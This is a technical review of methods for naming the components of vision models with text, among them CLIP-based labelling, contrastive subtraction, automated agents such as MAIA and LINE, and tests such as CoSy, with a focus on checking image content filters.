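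With real images, the method changed one component's label from "spider" to "spider web". Nearly all the top images showed both, but one showed a web without a spider, and the contrasting images contained insects and spiders without webs. SemanticLens had labeled another component "resort area". Using contrasting images of other outdoor scenes, the method changed this to "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts. On average, the new labels also predicted activations better in tests with generated images.

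This kind of correction could matter a good deal for a filter. If a component's top images are all nudes, the ordinary average will give it a label about nudity whether it responds to skin, a pose or a bedroom. If it responds to bedrooms, subtracting other nudes that barely activate it might produce a label that reflects this.

The subtraction can also remove too much. One component responded to elephants, and SemanticLens labelled it "elephant". Its contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. At full strength, the subtraction removed most of the animal meaning, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. At a strength of 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

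The problem is worse when all the images look alike. In a collection of close-up photographs of skin, the top images and their contrasting partners had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For a pair that similar, full subtraction leaves only 0.28 of the original vector's length, and much of what remains may be noise. Half-strength subtraction worked better than full subtraction on this collection, although full or nearly full strength had worked best on ordinary photographs. A filter's borderline cases may well resemble the skin collection more than ImageNet.

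A more basic problem is that the method can mislabel a component that responds only to a combination, such as cats in cartons. The contrasting images would again be cats without cartons, so the method would again produce the label "carton". Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no principled way to choose the strength. A reviewer could run the method at several strengths and treat any label that changes between them as a guess that still needs testing.

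### Learning a map from one model to another

Top images represent only a component's highest activations, and most of its influence comes from the rest. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use a route that avoids this limit. They run many images through both the model under study and CLIP, and fit a matrix M and a vector d so that

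M · (the model's representation of an image) + d ≈ CLIP's embedding of that image

The fit minimises the squared error over all the training images. The map can then move the model's representation of a new picture into CLIP's space, where it can be compared with texts. One check is whether, when a classifier answers "truck", the mapped picture lies closer to "wheels" than to "ears".

Mangal and colleagues use the matrix M to map whole images, but M also contains a vector for every component of the layer they map. Column k is the change in the mapped embedding when component k's activation rises by 1. One could label this vector as SemanticLens labels its averages, but the label would be risky for components that usually fire together, because the fit can divide their combined effect between their columns almost arbitrarily.

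### When the model is CLIP itself

Many filters contain CLIP's own image encoder. Placing its components in the shared space doesn't require top images or a learned map, because what each component adds to the final embedding is already a vector in that space.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed how to separate these contributions. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector that will become the embedding. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from the patches, followed by a block of neurons. A layer adds its output to the running total and does not replace it, so the final embedding is a sum:

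embedding = starting vector + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all neuron blocks

Each head's contribution is in turn a sum over the patches, so we can calculate how much of it comes from each part of the image.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their average over many images and measured how well CLIP still classified ImageNet. For one large model, replacing the direct contributions of all the neuron blocks lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the 64 attention heads in the last four layers, and little came from the early attention layers.

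A head contributes a whole vector for each image, so one word is seldom enough to describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues use an algorithm called TextSpan to look for a set of texts along which its contributions vary. They asked ChatGPT for 3,498 general descriptions of images and embedded them. For each head, TextSpan picks the description whose match with the head's output varies most from image to image. It then removes that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next pick accounts for something new. It repeats these steps up to 60 times. Each direction it picks gives one number per image and so counts as a component.

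For some heads the descriptions have an obvious theme. One head's list starts with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and people name the head "shapes" after reading it. Other heads have lists about colours, numbers of objects, textures or places. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates the naming by showing ChatGPT five heads named by hand and asking it to name the others. Many heads have no clear theme. They may have no single role, the pool may lack the right descriptions, or a role may appear only when several heads act together.

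The model kept an accuracy of 72.77% with 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by averages. This result alone is not strong support for the descriptions, because a head in this model can vary along only 64 directions, and 60 descriptions of almost any kind would cover most of them. The descriptions also beat both random directions and common English words at every list length, including the short ones, which is stronger evidence.

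Using the names to change the model gives better evidence. In a standard test, CLIP must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background may suggest the wrong answer. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it was right 47.7% of the time. Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads they had named as location heads and replaced their outputs with averages, which raised accuracy to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials. In the largest model they tried, replacing the location heads' outputs raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

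The decomposition is especially useful for filters that put a linear classifier on top of CLIP, because the classifier's score is also a sum of one part per head, apart from a constant and any common scaling. Suppose the onion photograph scores 0.9 and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. If the shape head contributes 0.6 and the colour head 0.1, then without the shape head's part the score would be 0.3 and the picture would have passed. This is stronger evidence than finding that a component with a suspicious label fired, because it connects the component to the filter's decision. However, the decomposition covers only direct contributions, so it leaves out any early layer that supplied the shape head with its information.

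### Neurons that act through later layers

The neurons inside the blocks are harder to label because their direct contribution to the embedding is almost constant. Switching one off often changes the output little too, since other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) follow one path from a neuron to the image embedding, through the attention heads of later layers. For each image patch and each head in a later layer, they multiply the neuron's activation at that patch by the head's attention to it and by a fixed vector determined by the model's weights. The sum of these products is the neuron's second-order effect on the image.

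This effect has two properties that make labelling easier. For any one neuron it is significant for fewer than 2% of images. It also points in roughly the same direction each time, so one can write

effect on an image ≈ x · r + b

where r is a fixed direction for the neuron, b is a constant vector, and only the number x depends on the image. The approximation is not close in every respect. In the layer they examined most, the main direction accounted for about 48% of the variation in the effects. Yet replacing the true effects with the approximation hardly changed CLIP's accuracy, so the rest of the variation seems to matter little for classification.

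Because r lies in the shared space, Gandelsman and colleagues can write it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, chosen from a pool of common words or generated descriptions. Unlike the average in SemanticLens, this sum can represent several unrelated concepts without blending them. The texts chosen for one neuron included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images on which the neuron had the largest effects showed both boats and cars. A negative weight means that the neuron moves the embedding away from that text.

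The wording of a label depends heavily on the pool of candidate texts. Another neuron's list included "woodworking" and "cedar" when the pool held common words, and began with a wooden sled and a wooden cutting board when it held full descriptions. Both lists are about wood. The four or so texts that a reader sees are also only the start of the label, since it took 128 per neuron to come close to the model's original accuracy.

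### The gap between pictures and texts

All these methods compare image vectors with text vectors. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that pictures and texts occupy two completely separate regions of the space, which they call the modality gap. A picture of a carton and the word "carton" therefore lie in different regions, even though CLIP's training pulls matching pairs together.

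CLIP's image and text embeddings each occupy a narrow region of the shared space. The average cosine was 0.47 between two random images and 0.51 between two random captions, whereas unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions would normally have a cosine near 0. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1.

A constant offset between pictures and texts can place a picture closer to an unrelated picture than to the word for what it shows. Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first is 0.6 for all pictures and −0.6 for all texts, and the other two stand for carton and cat. A picture of a carton is then (0.6, 0.8, 0), a picture of a cat is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the word "carton" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The carton picture has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the word "carton" and 0.36 with the cat picture.

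The gap usually doesn't change which label fits a component best, because it lowers every word's score by a similar amount. The word "cat" would score −0.36 here, far below "carton". The gap also has little effect on TextSpan, which uses the variation in scores between images, because an offset shared by all images doesn't change that variation. But a cosine of 0.28 may be an excellent match between an image and a text and a poor one between two images, so a reviewer who searches the components with a photograph can't reuse the cutoff for words. SemanticLens's subtraction helps with text queries, because the phrase with no word also lies in the text region, so subtracting it cancels much of the offset.

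The gap also complicates the subtraction of contrasting images. In the two-direction example, the vectors shared only the cat, but real embeddings of two pictures also share whatever all pictures share. With the extra number included, the top image becomes (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and the contrasting image (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their product is now 0.872, and full subtraction gives a score of 0.48 for carton and −0.06 for cat. The method now subtracts too much of the cat direction, so it slightly favours things that are unlike cats. The same effect may have contributed to the change from elephant to tree.

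Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues showed that an untrained network maps its outputs into a narrow cone, and that different random starting weights produce different cones. The outputs of CLIP's two encoders therefore start out apart, and Liang and colleagues argue that training preserves the distance. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains after training even when experimenters remove such causes, and attributes it to the training objective. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training and captions that omit much of what the picture shows.

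The 2025 paper notes that two earlier attempts to narrow the gap between the image and text regions after training could make CLIP worse at its tasks, and Liang and colleagues sometimes improved its classification by widening the gap. It is therefore safer for a reviewer to leave the space unchanged before labelling, and to judge a label by how much better it matches the component than other labels do.

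## How can a model write the label itself?

Each method described so far chooses its label from texts collected beforehand, and the right description may not be among them. For example, one channel in a network that classifies scenes fires for patches of grass near animals but not for grass alone. A vocabulary of objects and materials has no entry for that. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which describes such a component in free text. Later methods also aim to write free-text descriptions, but they replace almost every part of MILAN's procedure.

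### MILAN: a captioner trained on components

MILAN starts with the 15 images that most activate a component, each with a mask marking where the component fired. It has to describe what the marked regions have in common, whereas an ordinary captioning model describes one whole image. MILAN's developers therefore collected their own training data by taking about 20,000 components from seven vision models and asking three people per component what the regions shared.

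The resulting 60,000 descriptions trained two networks. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the regions E would write the description d. The other sees no images and estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any component at all. MILAN combines them:

label = the description d with the highest log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 1, this score is pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a description becomes given the images. Like the correction in CLIP-Dissect's score, the second term counters descriptions that would fit any images. Suppose "animals" has log p(d | E) = −3 and log p(d) = −4, while "grass near animals" has −4 and −12. A plain captioner, which uses only the first term, would choose "animals". MILAN sets λ to 0.2, which gives scores of −2.2 and −1.6, so the more specific description scores higher. With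 λ = 1, the correction penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions no longer read like normal English.

MILAN can't score every possible sentence, so it uses a beam search to find 50 descriptions that the captioner rates as likely, then ranks them by the formula. It still chooses from a list, but it generates a new list for each component.

On four networks held out of MILAN's training data, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, while Network Dissection's labels scored 0.21 to 0.25. Some of that advantage may come from style, because MILAN learned to write like the people whose descriptions served as the standard. MILAN also made plain mistakes on unfamiliar material. It called brass instruments "noodle dishes", and it described a component that fired for crowds as "athletes", although the athletes in the pictures were outside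 the marked regions.

### Describe-and-Dissect: captions, a summary and a test

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) blame such mistakes on MILAN's small training set. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines three existing models without training a new one. It first adds crops of strongly activating regions to the probing dataset, so that the top-activating images can include both details and whole scenes. BLIP, a captioning model, then describes each of these images separately. From the captions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, generates five candidate descriptions of what most of them share. It receives only the captions, so if they all mention a cat and none mentions the carton it sits in, "carton" is unlikely to become a candidate.

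The last step tests the candidates. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each, and the program ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the component. It then averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five best images, and a lower average is better. Squaring favours candidates whose images all rank fairly well. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 give an average of 86, while 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 give 51, so the second candidate scores better even though its plain average rank is slightly worse. The final score also depends on the similarity, measured with CLIP, between the candidate's generated images and the original top-activating ones.

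New images help separate what triggers the component from what merely appears alongside that trigger in the probing dataset. For a component that responds to cartons, both "cat" and "carton" may become candidates, but a generator given the prompt "cat" will usually draw a cat without a carton, so the component should stay inactive. In a crowdsourced study, people chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best more than twice as often as the strongest older method's label. However, the ranks only compare the five candidates with each other, so one ranks first even if all five are wrong.

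### Agents that run their own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), treats a description written in a single pass as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with experiments. Its system, MAIA, is an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many steps. A vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, receives a list of tools and a task, such as describing one component. It writes a short program, receives the results and writes another, repeating this until it is ready to give a description.

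The tools can fetch the component's top-activating images, generate new pictures and edit them. If the top images show bow ties, the agent can generate a bow tie on a pet and on a child, replace it with a plain shirt, and compare the activations. A successful edit is better evidence than a new picture because it changes only one thing. The image editor sometimes failed to follow instructions, so the developers told the agent to ask for replacements rather than removals.

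MAIA's developers also built artificial components for which they knew the right answer. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to a description by a human expert using the same tools in 53%. But MAIA sometimes looked for evidence that supported its first guess, or drew conclusions from very few images. One of its tools sends images to a new copy of the model that has no record of the earlier experiments, which reduces the bias toward the first guess but doesn't remove it. The developers still recommend human supervision.

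Agents such as MAIA are expensive to run. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), researchers reran MAIA with GPT-4o, which was cheaper than the original model, and paid about $65 for 100 components of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 components of a vision transformer. At the ResNet rate, labelling all 2,048 channels in that network's last block would cost about $1,300. CLIP-Dissect can label them in minutes. MAIA at first produced no description for about ten of the ResNet components and 20 of the transformer components, so the researchers had to repeat those runs.

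They also tried open models, which anyone can download, but these either wrote programs that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts, or accepted only one image at a time. OpenMAIA, another 2025 system, rebuilds the agent around open models. An agent built this way would suit an outside reviewer, who could store the exact models for a later rerun and would not have to send a company's confidential images to a third party.

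Labeling fewer components can limit the cost. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) first select the few dozen sparse-autoencoder features that a classifier needs, and recommend using agents to name only those. They still want a person to check every name. A reviewer could similarly label only the components that fired for a disputed picture.

### LINE: a scoreboard and ten rounds

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, keep the repeated experiments but fix their order, so the language model no longer decides which tool to use. Their method needs only the component's activations, without access to the model's weights. It proceeds as follows:

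1. The program runs 50 photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the vision model. It puts the five class names with the highest average activation on a scoreboard, along with five random ones, and scores all ten again on generated images.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words. Its instructions forbid it to repeat its own earlier proposals.
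3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five realistic photographs of the concept, each with a randomly chosen camera angle and lighting.
4. The vision model processes the five images. The concept's score is the component's mean activation on them, and the program adds it to the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model sees the three best concepts and proposes a summary, which the program scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

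Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the mean because the AUC often reaches its maximum for several concepts, so it can't rank them. The mean also needs no comparison images. They avoid crops because they suspect that captioners can't interpret them and therefore produce overly broad labels, such as "various perched creatures" from Describe-and-Dissect. SemanticLens avoids this problem by embedding its crops instead of captioning them.

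In one example of the loop, the highest-scoring starting concept for a component of a scene-classification network was "pool table", followed by "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62).

| Round | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
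| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting", which was not among the ImageNet classes, activated the component far more than "pool table" did. The language model's reasoning for this proposal was poor. It took the high scores for pool tables, dumbbells and barbells to mean exercise equipment used on a flat surface and involving weights, but pool tables have nothing to do with weights. The method doesn't need good reasoning in every round, because the component's activations determine which proposals succeed.

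The instructions did not forbid repeats, and rounds 1, 8 and 9 were wasted on concepts already on the starting scoreboard. "Dumbbell" scored exactly 0.72 both times, but this doesn't confirm the first result, because LINE uses fixed random seeds for each concept and the generator would have drawn the same pictures again.

The label also doesn't account for the pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop tends to follow the highest-scoring idea and neglect others, which is a serious weakness for polysemantic components. They think the summary describes the component's wider role well, but this is doubtful because "table-based exercise" scored lower than "pool table" alone. The network classifies scenes, so the component may respond to a kind of room, but the loop did not test "gym" or "games room" in any round.

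Across the models that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, the loop supplied the winning label for 25% of components on average. The others kept an ImageNet class name from the starting scoreboard. The starting list was therefore too short, but a longer one might have included some of the concepts the loop added. A list of 20,000 words, for example, might well include "weightlifting". The number of rounds also matters, since labels kept improving until about round 15 when Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed 20. A poor starting list can also mislead the search. For one component that responded to graduation clothing, the starting concepts were unrelated, and the loop never found the right one.

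### A check that can reject every candidate

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* takes candidate labels from a predefined vocabulary instead of writing its own. It picks two for each cluster of image crops but can reject all of them. It also skips components with no clear preference, which it measures as the ratio of the 99th-percentile activation to the median activation across the probing images. The standard cutoff is 10.

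For each remaining candidate, Stable Diffusion generates a set of images. The program computes

activation rate = generated images above the component's threshold / all images generated for the concept

where the threshold is the activation that only 1% of the probing images exceed. For one component, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had 0.26, although both had looked plausible from the top-activating images. The program then discards every candidate whose rate is below the average over all candidates. Describe-and-Dissect and LINE use generated images to find the best candidate, and LINE also uses the scores to prompt better proposals. Here the images test whether a candidate is good enough to keep, and nothing replaces a rejected one.

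The average activation rate was 73% without this check and 86% with it. Much of that increase is automatic, since removing the lowest values from any set raises its average. The network's final outputs provide better evidence, because their correct names are known and the labels were also closer to those names with the check. However, the cutoff depends on all the candidates in the run, so a label may pass when the reviewer analyses one group of components and fail when the reviewer adds another.

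An activation rate is a form of recall, so it doesn't measure what else makes the component fire. If a component responds to anything round and pale, the label "onion" would pass, and "breast" might too. LINE's mean activation has the same limitation. Before accepting either label, a reviewer would need to test the component on other round, pale things.

### More tools that can fail or change

With these methods, a reviewer can get a description that nobody thought to put on a list, without marking concepts in thousands of photographs. But the label then depends on a language model and an image generator as well as the vision model under review.

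Developers replace language models often. MAIA first used GPT-4V, *Beyond Top Activations* used GPT-4o, and *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model may propose different hypotheses, and a concept that the model never proposes can't become the label. Even with the same language model, LINE samples words at random, so another run can try different words unless the reviewer fixes the seeds. The section on stability discusses how much the labels change between runs.

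A good label can lose because the image generator draws it badly. If four of LINE's five images for a concept have an activation of 1.0 and one failed image has an activation of 0, the mean is 0.8, below the 0.88 for "pool table". Abstract phrases such as "weighted axis" are especially risky because the prompt's words about camera angle and lighting can dominate the picture. LINE keeps the images and scores from every round, so a reviewer can at least check whether the generator drew the right thing.

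Generators also draw some kinds of picture badly. When *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* labelled a network trained on satellite photographs, the average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated satellite images had the wrong viewpoint and texture. A reviewer checking an image filter needs to test labels about nudity or violence, but Stable Diffusion may return black images for these concepts if its safety checker is on. The component would then probably stay inactive, and the method could reject a correct label.

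## How can one test whether a label is correct?

Most components have no reference label to check against, because nobody decided in advance what they should detect. Researchers instead test how well a label predicts the component's activations. There are several such tests, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

### Components with a known answer

A classifier's output components are an exception because they already have names. A researcher can compare a method's labels with the class names, as Oikarinen and Weng did for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison is easy, and there is little doubt about the right answer.

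Checking a labelling method on output components, whose classes are known, tests the method and not the label that a reviewer wants to rely on. Training pushes an output component to respond to one nameable class, while a component in an earlier layer may respond to several things or to a pattern with no name. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output components and earlier ones may differ systematically. An image filter also has few output components. MultiHeaded has only five, far too few to estimate how often a method goes wrong.

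The MILAN paper used people's descriptions as the standard for judging labels in earlier layers. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this unreliable because it assumes every component has one correct description. If a component fires for both boats and cars, one person may write "boats" and another "vehicles", and a mismatch with either description doesn't show that a label is wrong.

### Asking people

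In the most common human test, raters judge whether a label fits a component's top-activating images. This measures only precision, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. For a component that fires for dogs and cats, "animal" would score as well as "pet".

Raters would need to see other images as well to detect the difference. Rating the whole probing dataset is too expensive, and a small random sample may contain hardly any images that activate the component. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), which also circulates as *Beyond Top Activations*, therefore uses importance sampling. Raters see the most informative images more often, and the calculation gives those images less weight to compensate. An image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one-tenth as much. This cost about a thirtieth as much as uniform sampling. A statistical model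 of the raters' mistakes then cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth. These savings make a human test of a few dozen disputed components realistic.

### Generating pictures of the label

*CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, replaces the raters with an image generator. The test has three steps:

1. A generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draws a set of images from the label, for example 50 pictures of a submarine.
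2. The vision model processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the program records the component's activation on each.
3. The program compares the two groups of activations.

The main score is INVERT's AUC. Here, each generated image is paired with each control image, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation. Chance level is 0.5. A second score, the mean activation difference, is the generated images' average activation minus the control images' average, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. It measures how far the activations rise, while the AUC depends only on their order.

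CoSy was first tested on 50 output components in each of four ImageNet classifiers. Generated images activated these components about as strongly as real photographs of the same class, or slightly more. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. The test can therefore distinguish a correct label from an arbitrary one. But this is an easy distinction, and a reviewer is more likely to have to choose between two plausible labels, such as "onion" and "round pale object".

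In the first benchmark, which covered 50 components from a late layer in each of six models, average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT. Some of MILAN's low scores may reflect the image generator's limits, because descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" are hard to draw as well as vague. INVERT may have had an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers, where components tend to respond to simple colours and textures.

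The result also depends on how the prompt is worded. A detailed close-up prompt produced the most realistic images of objects, while a plain "photo of" prompt worked better for scenes. Two reviewers who use different prompts could therefore give the same label different scores.

### Comparing the label with real photographs

Another test measures how well the label alone predicts the component's activation on real photographs. SigLIP, the relative of CLIP that Oikarinen and Weng used for their weighted sums, scores how well the label fits each photograph, and the program computes the correlation between those scores and the component's activations. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise exactly linearly with the scores, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

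This test covers the whole range of activations and needs no generator. But its result depends on SigLIP as well as the label. If SigLIP can't recognise a concept, even a perfect label will have a low correlation. If SigLIP and the labelling method make the same mistake, such as confusing onions with skin, a wrong label may look better than it is. The test also can't distinguish between things that always appear together. If every onion in the photographs lies in a basket, "onion" and "basket" may fit equally well.

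### Why a label can have a high AUC and a low correlation

Two comparisons from 2026 used both tests. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared their method, LINE, with three older methods on 100 components in each of six models. Four of the models were ResNets, two trained on images of objects and two on images of scenes, and the other two were vision transformers. The table shows averages over all six models.

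| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The correlations are easy to misread because Zaigrajew and colleagues print them in units of one-tenth, so LINE's entry of 0.47 means a correlation of 0.047. Another of their tables has an entry of 1.11, which would be impossible for an unscaled correlation.

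Bouanani and colleagues tested five labelling procedures on two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders attached to CLIP. They selected the 200 components with the highest average activation in each model. Across the procedures and three vocabularies, the average AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.28.

The same label can get both results. Suppose a component labelled "onion" fires for anything round and pale, which includes 100 of 1,000 real photographs, and only five of those 100 show onions. Generated images of onions activate the component more than the other 900 photographs do. They activate it about as much as the 100 do, so they have the higher activation in roughly half of those comparisons. The AUC is therefore (900 + 50)/1,000 = 0.95. However, the correlation between "shows an onion" and "the component fires" is 0.21, because onions account for only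 five of the 100 firings.

"Onion" therefore correctly names something that activates the component strongly but leaves out most of what it responds to. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is about 5% to 8% for correlations of 0.23 to 0.28 and about 0.2% for LINE's 0.047. SigLIP's errors may partly explain these low correlations, but incomplete labels also contribute. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts into one label, the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, while the AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

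A third measure from Bouanani and colleagues, which supports the same conclusion, divides the average activation on generated images by the component's highest activation on any probing image. For one ResNet-50, their own method's labels had an AUC of 0.92 with the best vocabulary, but the generated images reached only 41% of that maximum on average, and the correlation was 0.23. A reviewer who saw only the AUC would therefore think the labels were much more complete than the other two measures suggest.

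Correlations from different papers are not directly comparable. For CLIP-Dissect's labels on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Bouanani and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 and Zaigrajew and colleagues found 0.03, although both used SigLIP. The two tests differed in vocabulary and in how they selected components, among other things. A reviewer should therefore compare a label with alternatives under the same conditions rather than apply a pass mark from one paper to another set-up.

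### Who is ahead in the comparisons?

LINE has the highest AUC on all six models, partly because of the test conditions. It searches for labels whose generated images activate the component strongly, and CoSy scores labels in much the same way. Both used Stable Diffusion XL to generate the images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX.1, and left CoSy's unchanged, LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93. Its average correlation, which involves no generated images, was almost the same with both generators (0.047 and 0.046). Sharing a generator with the test therefore raises LINE's AUC, but LINE still leads the older methods without it.

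Describe-and-Dissect's last place is less certain, because a software bug affected its results on the two vision transformers. On the four ResNets, its average AUC is about 0.83, close to INVERT's 0.84. It also had the highest correlation of the four methods on both ResNets trained on scenes. Its labels are often broad, and a broad label may predict ordinary activations better than a narrow one that names only what activates the component most strongly.

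Whether LINE's repeated search was worthwhile can depend on the score used. The search raised the average AUC from 0.90, for the best starting concept, to 0.95, but it raised the average correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047 and lowered it on three of the six models. Each method tends to do best on the score that most resembles its own search criterion. In Bouanani and colleagues' comparison, the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng had the highest correlations whichever vocabulary was used, perhaps because that method fits its labels to the full range of activations.

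### Testing the tests

Since the scores disagree, Oikarinen and colleagues' two sanity checks help to decide which to trust. One check deletes half of a correct concept's marks, and the other adds as many false ones. A score passes a check on a component if it drops by more than 0.001. The table gives the share of components on which each score passed, averaged over several vision and language models.

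| Score | Half the marks deleted | False marks added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, as in ratings of top images | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| CoSy's AUC | 53% | 100% |
| CoSy's mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top and random images | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on all images | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images are marked as containing a concept, and the component fires on exactly those ten. If we delete five of the marks, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and the correlation from 1 to 0.71. The AUC falls only to 0.99975, counting ties as half, because the five images that are still marked have higher activations than 9,990 of the 9,995 others. The problem is especially serious for features of sparse autoencoders, which are designed to fire rarely.

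To save money, evaluators often use top-activating images for half of the test set and random images for the rest. Correlation is then no longer reliable, because the many strong activations make it behave more like precision. Importance sampling also shows some images more often, but it corrects for this with weights.

CoSy can't simply switch to a better score, because it marks only the generated images as examples of the concept. Some unmarked control photographs may also show onions. A score that was sensitive to missing marks would penalise a correct label whenever the component activated for one of those photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using a second model to mark every image, or combining two incomplete tests. The second option would measure recall on generated images, have people measure precision on the top-activating images, and combine the two in an F1 score. This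 would suit a reviewer well, because each test can reveal mistakes that the other misses.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but adding a constant to all of a component's activations can change the score considerably. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also used components with known concepts to measure how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, CoSy's AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67. These were mostly output components, so the ranking may not hold for earlier layers. The result is still a good reason to trust correlation over AUC when the two rank a pair of labels differently.

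### Removing the object from the picture

All these tests measure whether a concept and high activations occur together. A reviewer who wants to know whether the onions in one photograph caused the activation can remove the onions and measure the activation again. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this on photographs of scenes, instructing an image-editing model to remove the labelled object. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the activation of the component with that label fell almost to zero.

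These are selected examples from components that matched their labels strongly, and Zaigrajew and colleagues give no average over a larger set. The editor sometimes left part of the object in place or changed something else. For one component, the activation rose after one of six edits. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered activations by itself. Removing a different object from the same photograph with the same editor would be a useful control. If the activation falls just as much, the editing could be responsible.

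Even a perfect edit can't show that the label is specific enough, because removing the onions would also stop a component that responds to anything round and pale from activating. The reviewer could replace the onions with eggs, and then with onions cut into strips. If the component still activates for the eggs but not for the strips, shape explains its activation better than the presence of onions does.

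### Beyond everyday photographs

Most of these results come from pictures of common objects and scenes. Bouanani and colleagues also labelled 64 sparse-autoencoder features in a CLIP model for skin lesions, using about 25,000 close-up medical images. They had no suitable image generator for CoSy, so they relied on correlation alone. They replaced SigLIP with DermLIP, an image-text model for dermatology.

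The first vocabulary contained only eight diagnoses. GPT-5.2 then proposed more labels after seeing, for each component, the images that activated it most and similar images that activated it weakly. The table gives the average correlations. The results for everyday photographs come from a vocabulary extended in the same way.

| Labelling method | Skin, eight diagnoses | Skin, extended vocabulary | Everyday photographs, extended vocabulary |
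|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Contrastive, full subtraction | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Contrastive, half subtraction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Weighted sum | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The weighted sum was the best method on photographs and the worst on skin images with the extended vocabulary. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to its settings and to how seldom the features fired. The standard errors on skin images are 0.02 to 0.03, so half subtraction's lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a method's rank on ImageNet is a poor guide to its rank on specialised images.

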